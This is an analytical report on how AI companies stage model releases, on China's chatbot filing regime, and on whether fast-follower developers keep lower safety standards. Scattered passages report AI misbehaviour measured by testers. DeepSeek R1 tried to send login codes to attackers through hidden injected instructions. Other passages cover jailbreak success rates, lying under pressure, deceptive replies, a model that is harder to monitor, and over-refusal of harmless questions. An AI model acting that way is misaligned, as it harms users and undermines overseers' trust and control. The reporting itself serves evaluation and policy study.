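In a staged release, a company gives a model to a few users first and adds more as it learns about the risks. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing larger versions over about nine months. In 2026, the stages depended on who the users were. Anthropic began with companies that maintain widely used software. In June it added power, water and health organisations, choosing most of them because a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

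Anthropic never gave the public access to a Mythos model without the added safeguards. In December 2026, it still limited Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations, while anyone could use Fable 5.2, which runs on the same underlying model (Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*). The last stage was therefore the public release of a more restricted product, and its timing depended on the safeguards.

Staged release works less well for open-weight models because a developer can't recall them. For this reason, OpenAI postponed its open-weight model in July 2025 to run more safety tests (The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*). It released the model about three and a half weeks later.

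A bank's security team is also unlikely to discover how a chatbot treats a lonely teenager. To find everyday faults, a company could first release a new version to a random 1% of its users. If the chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, that group has a million. A fault that occurs once in a million conversations would have a 63% chance of appearing on the first day and a 95% chance of appearing within three days. The other 99% of users would not yet face it. Somebody must still notice the fault, and a trial of a few days would not reveal dependence that takes months to develop.

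### When a head start helps defenders

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a laboratory that must decide when to give a defender and an attacker access to its new AI model. Both look for the same software flaw. The defender must find the flaw, write, test and ship a repair, and then wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write code to exploit it, or work backwards from a repair the defender has shipped.

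Each step has a fixed chance of success per week, so a step with a 25% chance takes four weeks on average. The chances rise with the newer model. Adding up the average times, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the old model and Mythos Preview as the new one, gives the following:

| Who has the new model | Defender ships a repair | Attacker can exploit the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
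| Both | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Only the defender | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

Releasing the AI model to both sides at the same time increases the attacker's average lead from about a week and a half to three weeks. If only the defender has it, the defender finishes about a week and a half ahead on average. These figures leave out the time users take to install the repair and the attacker's option of studying the repair. When the calculation includes both, giving the defender the best head start makes attacks about a fifth less frequent than releasing the AI model publicly right away.

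Withholding the model from everyone keeps the defender in the first row. The Commerce Department's order had some of this effect, because it took Mythos 5 away for two weeks from the security teams the model was meant to help.

With two flaws to repair, the best head start is 24 weeks, but this figure depends on a cost of delay that the researchers had to assume. The weekly chances are also estimates, which GPT-5.1 produced by playing five kinds of security expert. The finding that defenders should get a head start is more secure, since it was the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases when the researchers varied the estimates.

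The model includes only one laboratory, a serious omission when launches come so close together. If another developer releases an equally capable model without safeguards, the head start ends. Open-weight models are roughly three to seven months behind, so a 24-week head start might not last. The argument also applies only when there is an attacker. Delaying a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, for example, helps only if its developer uses the time to find and fix the fault.

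### China's review of public chatbots

China's rules for generative AI took effect on August 15, 2023. An April draft would have required every provider to pass a security assessment before launch. The final text limited this to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and to services offered to the public within China, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. In practice, that still covers most general-purpose chatbots. The process has five main steps:

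1. The company works out which procedure applies. It must file a service that runs on a model it has trained, modified or deployed itself. If it only rents a model that has already been through filing, it registers its app through a shorter procedure (AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*).
2. It checks its training data for illegal content, both before collecting the data and by sampling afterwards, as ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* explains.
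3. It tests the chatbot against a national standard, Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since November 2025. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, 500 questions the chatbot should refuse and 500 it should answer.
4. It sends its own assessment, its question sets and a list of blocked keywords to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China. The national office then does a second review.
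5. Once it has passed, it displays the model's name and filing number in its product.

Tech Jacks Solutions says filing takes three to six months and registration takes two to three. Officials in Beijing said in February 2026 that individual guidance had cut the city's average filing time to two months (GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026)).

By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps had completed registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The announcement includes only successes, so it gives no failure rate. It lists just one change to an existing filing in two months, so ordinary updates may rarely go back for review, although a company might file a new version as a new service.

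The regulator approved the first chatbots as a group. Baidu had unveiled Ernie Bot in March 2023 but limited it to invited users until August 31, when SenseTime, Baichuan and Zhipu (now Z.ai) also opened their chatbots to the public. Whatever the regulator intended, approving rivals together removed most of the first-mover advantage that drives the race in Choi and colleagues' model.

It is much less clear whether the review makes chatbots safer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that a 2024 draft of the standard mainly covered content the Communist Party objects to, including criticism of the party, pornography and hate speech. The company runs the tests itself. Under the standard's 2024 predecessor, a chatbot passed if 90% of its answers to 1,000 sampled questions were acceptable, which allowed 100 bad ones.

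The standard's limit on refusals is worth copying. A chatbot may refuse no more than 5% of the 300 harmless questions that testers sample (Tech Jacks Solutions). This prevents a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse nearly everything, as it could in many of the safety tests described earlier.

Scholars disagree about how strict the system is. Angela Huyue Zhang, quoted in ChinaTalk, says many companies now only have to register their assessments. Matt Sheehan, also quoted there, says officials turned registration into something close to a licence by withholding acceptance. Filing hasn't stopped all violations. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, regulators took action against more than 14,000 AI products, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). That is about nine times the number of services and apps that had completed either procedure by the end of June.

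### Proposals to make everyone wait

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The letter did not specify a waiting period. According to Axios, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote on X that pacing should mean giving laboratories enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than imposing a fixed delay.

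Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that a company with a much stronger model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He also wants mandatory outside tests and a government power to block risky training, but opposes a general pause. The wait would apply to a model's use inside the company, so by itself it wouldn't delay a chatbot's launch.

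Three proposals in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. They differ in what happens before a launch:

| Proposal | Main restraint | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model | The wait depends on how fast the regulator works |
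| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Power to block a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Power to block, evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast abilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

Approval before release would reverse current policy, because President Trump's executive order of June 2026 rules out mandatory licensing.

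Companies would still race to launch first under a common waiting period. If one company finishes its model three weeks before another and both must wait 90 days, the first still launches three weeks earlier. But neither can launch sooner by skipping tests that fit into the 90 days, so careful testing costs much less in lost sales. This is the main advantage over a single company's promise to wait. Several developers have already weakened or abandoned such promises.

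### Objections to a common delay

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to protect themselves. A large developer can sell its older models while it waits, but a start-up with one product may run out of money. Exempting small companies would help them, but some fast followers could then launch without waiting. China's 1,245 filings suggest that many providers can still launch when a review is required, though they don't show how many companies gave up.

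A delay could also let Chinese developers catch up. A 90-day wait before release could use up nearly all of the 93-day lead that the best public closed models had over China's Kimi K3.1 Pro in early December. Chinese chatbots face a wait at home too, but their developers can publish the weights abroad without waiting. But developers that train on a leading model's answers can't start until it is public, so a later release would slow them as well. Losing the lead is a more serious objection to Amodei's wait, which would slow the development of the next model as well as its sale.

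American competition law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so it would be legally risky for rivals such as OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on a later launch date, even if their aim is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected this defence. A company can pause alone, and Congress can order every company to wait. An agreement on how to test for a danger would carry less legal risk, as long as each company still chose its own launch date.

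Finally, a regulator needs enough skilled people. If ten developers each released seven versions a year and each review took 30 days, nearly six reviews would be under way at once. With ten specialists on each, the regulator would need almost 60 people for testing alone. The EU's unit had 36 people when its powers took effect. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI sent its own experts to Washington to answer the government's questions. China handles far more products by having companies test their own, but each product is reviewed in less depth.

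The regulator would also need criteria for blocking a model. When Commerce suspended Fable 5, the industry had no agreed way to rate the seriousness of a method for bypassing safeguards. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would rate each bypass by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The first criterion depends on what rival models can already do, so as those models improve, the same bypass would count as less serious.

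## Do fast followers have lower safety standards?

Companies that trail the leading developers generally publish less about safety and use fewer outside testers, but their models don't always behave worse. These companies also tend to be smaller, based in China or committed to open weights, so the gap doesn't prove that following a rival makes a company careless. There is little evidence on whether a rival's launch changes a company's conduct. Across the industry, models have improved on some safety tests while companies have become less open. The best causal evidence comes from other industries, where competition has lowered standards in some markets and raised them in others.

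### Three different claims

People who say that fast launches lower safety standards may mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Followers are less careful than leaders | Followers do worse on the same tests under the same conditions | Followers also differ in size, country and business |
| A company becomes less careful when a rival is close | The same company tests less after a rival moves unexpectedly | Rivals launch so often that one is nearly always close |
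| The whole industry's standard falls as launches speed up | Successive models do worse on an unchanged test | The tests, the models' abilities and the mix of companies change too |

Suppose three leading companies always test their chatbots for 20 days and three newcomers always test for five, regardless of what their rivals do. The newcomers have lower safety standards, but competition has not led any company to lower its own. The industry's average testing time still falls from 20 days to 12.5 when the newcomers arrive.

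Who counts as a follower also depends on the date. Anthropic and Google released their chatbots in 2023, after ChatGPT, and both now rank among the leaders in ability and in most comparisons of safety. Most of the comparisons below are between the companies with the strongest models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) and the rest, which isn't quite the same as comparing first movers with followers.

### Grades for nine developers

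The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index covers evidence up to June 3. Seven outside experts reviewed 37 indicators in six areas, such as testing, current harms and governance. Each expert graded the areas closest to their field and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is the average of the six area scores.

| Developer | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score (A = 4.0) | Grade for risk assessment | Answered the survey |
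|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D- | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | No |

The letter grades appear to be rounded down, so OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points. The followers moved more in the rankings, with Meta rising from sixth place to fourth and xAI falling from fourth to seventh.

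The five developers that answered the institute's survey all rank above the four that didn't. xAI answered for earlier editions but not this one. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the reviewers evidence they lack about companies that didn't. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice.

Some of the underlying facts are more informative than the grades. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all named outside groups that had tested their leading models before release. Z.ai said it had commissioned no such tests, and the institute found no mention of any from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral. Anthropic has offered rewards of up to $35,000, and OpenAI up to $25,000, for ways around their models' biological safeguards. xAI's reward programme excludes model behaviour, and the institute found no public programme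 at Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral.

But the leaders weren't better on every point. Meta reported that outside testing of its Muse Spark model finished before most staff could use it, whereas OpenAI said its outside testing ended only after broad internal use.

Mistral objects that the index penalises open-weight models. It told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that its customers decide how to deploy its models and can add the safety controls they need. This is a fair point about filters, which a deployer can install, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework, since Meta published one while still releasing its main models with open weights.

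### Grades compared with behaviour

The index also includes the results of standard safety tests, in which followers sometimes did better than leaders. The institute had no results for Meta's Muse Spark.

| Model | HELM Safety (higher is better) | AIR-Bench (higher is better) | Attacks on agents (lower is better) | Dangerous virology questions (lower is better) | Lying under pressure (lower is better) |
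|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 44.5 | 42.3 | 17.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 41.5 | 84.0 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 68.0 | 99.5 | 53.8 |
| Z.ai's GLM 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 75.8 | 98.4 | 15.8 |
| Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max | 0.98 | 0.86 | Not available | 99.5 | 38.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 90.1 | 43.9 | 48.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 90.9 | 100.0 | 32.6 |
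| Mistral Large 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 90.9 | 100.0 | 58.6 |

The first two tests mainly measure how models respond to harmful requests. Qwen came first on one and GLM on the other, although both developers received an F for risk assessment. Grok refused far more of the dangerous virology questions than GPT-5.5 or Gemini did. On the test of lying under pressure, Gemini did worse than four of the five followers. Only Mistral's model came last or tied for last on every test.

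The leaders are clearly better at resisting attacks on agents, where an attacker tries to make a model misuse its tools. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that another tracker also found large differences in how models behave as agents, with open-weight models doing worst.

High refusal scores call for some caution. GLM 5.1 may refuse too much, since it scored only 0.46 on the part of HELM Safety that tests whether a model refuses harmful requests but answers harmless ones that resemble them. Gemini's averages also don't match the institute's detailed figures. Its HELM average omits a zero on a social bias test and would be 0.70 with it included, and its AIR-Bench average is lower than all four scores it should combine.

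### Rankings of disclosure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they disclose about their data, models and users. IBM, which is not a leader in general-purpose chatbots, scored 95, the highest in the index's history. A middle group of Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Within that group, DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26 (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15.

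The gap between leaders and followers is therefore smaller here than in the safety grades. The largest falls since 2024 were at Mistral (37 points), Meta (29) and OpenAI (14), while Anthropic, Google and Amazon each lost six points or fewer. Part of each fall may reflect stricter scoring, because the researchers changed the indicators in 2025. But some companies did withdraw information they used to publish. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used in training, but in 2025 it did not.

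Companies that build agents on other developers' models disclose even less. A Cambridge-led team examined 30 AI agents, using information available up to the end of 2025. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four, all from the three leading developers, had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer published no results from its own safety tests, and 23 had no published results from outside testers.

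Outside China, nearly all these agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so a deployer could cite the model's system card. But that card doesn't cover the memory, tools and permissions the deployer added.

These rankings support the first claim as it applies to disclosure, although IBM is a striking exception. They are weaker evidence about safety itself, because a company that publishes more about its product doesn't necessarily have a safer one.

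### American government tests of Chinese models

In September 2025, the US testing centre, CAISI, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones (CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*). The testers used publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. DeepSeek's models gave harmful answers in 95% to 100% of these tests, compared with 5% to 12% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. When the testers hid malicious instructions in material that an agent had to read, DeepSeek's R1 tried to send login codes to the attacker in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

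CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a more mixed picture of a newer Chinese model. None of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, but never refused any of ten tasks that involved building an attack on a known software flaw. It answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models tested, but many more than the American ones.

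The comparison is slightly uneven because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers but tested the American models' safeguards through online services with the developers' filters switched on. Z.ai's own service might have blocked more requests. But CAISI's version is the relevant one for someone who downloads the weights.

In a joint British and American test, the safeguards on Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking, CAISI reports. But TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the American models in the comparison had their outer safeguards switched off. The comparison therefore measured hacking skill and can't show whose product is better protected.

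### Other reasons why followers may score lower

Company size is one alternative explanation. CAISI put Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, about a fifth of the level at which California requires a developer to publish a safety framework. A company that small has fewer people to run tests, answer surveys and write long system cards, even if it isn't rushing to launch.

Country and regulation are hard to separate. Chinese companies face binding rules and make fewer voluntary promises, which may lower their scores on an index that counts voluntary policies. Their scores rise where Chinese law is stricter. China requires labels on AI-generated text, so the Future of Life Institute credits DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba with marking it. Among the other six companies, the institute found a working system for marking text only at Google.

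The five open-weight developers in the transparency index scored higher on average than the eight closed ones, partly because of IBM. But open-weight models are at a disadvantage in tests of safeguards because they lack developer filters. CAISI's 2025 comparison included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss among the American models, so open weights may not explain all of DeepSeek's poor results.

The judges' views matter too. Axios points out that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This could lower every company's grade, especially for companies that dismiss such risks, as the reviewers say Mistral does. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much the reviewers disagreed. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek was part of a presidential plan that requires tests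 of foreign AI, and the US government has an interest in how Chinese models compare with American ones.

With only nine companies and at least five such differences between them, no statistical adjustment can isolate the effect of being a follower. A better comparison would pair followers with leaders of similar size, in the same country and with the same kind of release, but hardly any such pairs exist.

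### Late and missing system cards

The second claim is that a company lowers its own safety standards under pressure from rivals. People in the laboratory race games often copied an opponent's unsafe move, several safety frameworks allow weaker precautions when rivals are careless, and outside testers now get days instead of months. None of this shows that a particular rival's launch caused a particular company to hurry.

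The release date of a system card is easier to establish than the date of a test. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* lists two well-known gaps in system card publication from 2025, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. The table adds other cases, including one where the card was published on time.

| Product and launch | System card | A rival launch close by | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
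| OpenAI's deep research, February 2, 2025 | 23 days later | DeepSeek R1, 13 days before | It had tested the product before launch and did more tests before widening access |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 25, 2025 | About three weeks later | DeepSeek's updated V3, one day before | The release was "experimental" |
| GPT-4.1, April 14, 2025 | None, though OpenAI published some test results in May | Meta's Llama 4, nine days before | It was not a frontier model |
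| Grok 4, July 9, 2025 | About six weeks later | Kimi K2, two days after | None from xAI, though an adviser said it had tested for dangerous abilities |
| Grok 4.1, November 17, 2025 | Same day | Gemini 3 Pro, one day after | Not needed |
| GLM-5.2, June 16, 2026 | No safety results from Z.ai, according to CAISI | Claude Fable 5, seven days before | None known |

Leaders and followers both appear among the late cases, which counts against a simple version of the first claim. Every late or missing card in the table has a rival's launch within two weeks, but this is weak evidence for the second claim because it would usually happen by chance. If a company has five rivals, and each launches every seven weeks on unrelated dates, the probability that at least one launches within a week on either side of any given day is 1 − (5/7)⁵, or 81%.

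The model releases of November 2025 are evidence against the claim. OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic all released major models within about eleven days, and all four published model cards at launch. If having a close rival were enough to make companies skip publishing them, it should have happened then. However, California had passed SB 53 two months earlier, and the companies may have been preparing for its disclosure rules.

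A late card also doesn't prove that the tests were late, since a company may finish testing and then take weeks to write up the results. The delay still matters to customers, who must decide whether to use the product before they can read about its risks. OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 raises a different problem, because a cheaper or less capable model may add no new catastrophic danger and still treat a distressed user differently than its predecessor did.

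### How to isolate the effect of a rival's launch

A good study would focus on a launch that surprised competitors, because companies often know roughly when a rival will launch and choose their own dates accordingly. DeepSeek's R1 is a good candidate because its low cost and wide popularity surprised many people in January 2025. Researchers could examine models that were in their last weeks of testing when R1 came out.

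They would also need a comparison group, such as developers that sell to a different market and faced little competition from R1. Suppose the exposed companies cut outside testing from 20 days to 14, while the others cut it from 20 to 18. The second group's two-day cut estimates how much the exposed companies would have cut anyway, so the estimated effect of R1 is the remaining four days. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without R1.

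The number of days a company spends on testing would be a poor measure of its safety standards by itself, since automated tests can do more in less time. An outside body could run the same tests on every product on its launch day and count the serious faults that appeared in the next 60 days. It would also need private records of when each company first planned to launch, because a company that kept to its original date wasn't reacting to a competitor.

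If testing time typically varies by about six days from one release to the next, such a study would need roughly 70 releases in each of four groups (exposed and unexposed, before and after) to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-day effect. Ten developers making seven releases a year each would take four years to produce all 280. Comparing each company with its own past could reduce the number needed.

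The suspension of Claude Fable 5 was close to a natural experiment on whether rivalry shortens testing, because it removed a competing product for reasons unrelated to OpenAI's own tests. If rivalry does shorten testing, OpenAI should have tested for longer once it faced less competition. But OpenAI was also limiting GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so nobody can tell how it would have used the extra time without that request.

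### Has the whole industry become less careful?

For the third claim, the most useful evidence comes from the same measure applied to successive models or years.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Expert time needed to find a general jailbreak for biological misuse, in two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Deceptive replies in a sample of ChatGPT conversations | 4.8% (o3) | 2.1% (GPT-5 with reasoning) |
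| Average transparency score | 58 (2024) | 41 (2025) |
| Safety grades of eight developers, Winter 2025 to Summer 2026 | – | One higher, three unchanged, four lower |

The first row comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), and the second comes from OpenAI's own measurements. The institute still found a general jailbreak in every system it tested, and it reports large differences between companies. Both improvements happened while launches were frequent, so fast releases evidently don't prevent progress on a danger that a company works hard to reduce.

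The assessments in the last two rows mostly measure disclosure and policy, and both changed their criteria. In the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute added indicators on military use and serious incidents, which probably lowered some grades. But the new indicators can't explain why the reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening promises to pause.

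Other results are mixed. The McGill audit found little overall change between two Gemini models. GPT-6 Astra triggered fewer warnings of misbehaviour than its predecessor but was harder to monitor.

Chatbots' refusals may also improve more slowly than their ability to help attackers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) found that recent reasoning models were much more capable of persuasion and manipulation than earlier generations. Suppose a new model halves an attacker's chance of getting past its safeguards, from 10% to 5%, but its help means that attackers who get past them succeed 4% of the time instead of 1%. The overall chance of a successful attack doubles, from 0.1% to 0.2%. The company could truthfully report that its safeguards had improved, even though its product had become more dangerous.

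None of these trends shows what would have happened if companies had launched more slowly. Models might have improved more with longer tests, or they might have improved less because companies also learn from real use.

### Drug reviews near a deadline

Other industries offer better evidence of cause and effect. A 1992 law gave the FDA target dates for deciding on new drugs. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the last two months before their deadlines with drugs approved at other times. The drugs approved just before their deadlines had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a new warning of the most serious kind.

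The estimates are imprecise because few drugs are withdrawn. The plausible range for the first figure is 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff disputed the data and found no significant effect in their own analysis, but Carpenter and colleagues maintained their conclusion after making corrections. Difficult cases may also take longer to review, so drugs approved near the deadline might have been riskier from the start.

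The finding is relevant to a chatbot whose launch date is fixed before its tests are complete. It is less relevant to rivalry, because the pressure came from a law and fell on the regulator. A similar effect could arise if a government gave itself 30 days to test each new model and put the deadline ahead of the result.

A study of scientists comes closer to a race between companies. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein examined researchers competing to be the first to publish a protein's structure, the quality of which can be measured objectively. The most promising proteins attracted more competitors, and researchers determined their structures faster and less accurately. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests that the race was partly responsible. But a flawed protein structure rarely injures anyone, and the scientists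 who publish it don't face lawsuits from millions of users, as a chatbot company might.

### Vehicle inspections and credit ratings

In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet pollution limits. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars, and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. New garages also used leniency to win business, and this finding is the closest to the claim about fast followers.

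The researchers compared garages over time and accounted for differences between the cars, but nobody assigned competitors to the garages at random. Emissions tests are also unusual because the driver wants to pass and other people breathe the pollution. A chatbot user who wants help with something harmful is in much the same position, and a new company can attract that user by refusing less. The comparison fits badly when the user is the one who gets hurt, since few people want wrong medical advice.

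Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch, from roughly a tenth of the market to a third between 1997 and 2007. In industries where Fitch grew faster, the two established agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting which borrowers would default.

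Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the question and argued that differences between industries, rather than competition from Fitch, explained the pattern. If Becker and Milbourn are right, the lesson applies more to the companies that test chatbots than to those that make them. A developer that can choose among several paid testers might prefer the most lenient.

### When competition raises standards

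A new competitor can also be stricter. A.M. Best once dominated the rating of American insurance companies. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips found in *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market* (2012) that when Standard & Poor's entered that market, it required stronger finances for a comparable rating. The better insurers in each of A.M. Best's categories then sought a second rating to show they were better than the rest. A follower can therefore win customers with higher standards if some customers want proof of quality.

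English hospitals provide evidence about safety itself. From 2006, patients could choose among several hospitals, and the government paid a fixed price per treatment, so hospitals had more reason to compete on quality. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared how death rates changed in areas with many and few competing hospitals. A 10% fall in market concentration went with a fall of about 3% in deaths within 30 days of a heart attack.

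Chatbot users are in a weaker position than those patients, who had family doctors to advise them and could look up some information about hospitals. A person choosing between two assistants can compare their speed and style within minutes but would almost never see a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. Competition for business customers is more likely to reward safety, because they can demand test results before they sign a contract. Wan and colleagues found that the four companies in the transparency index that sell mainly to businesses disclosed considerably more than the others. The difference may have other causes, but it is consistent with the idea that customers who ask about a product's risks get better answers.
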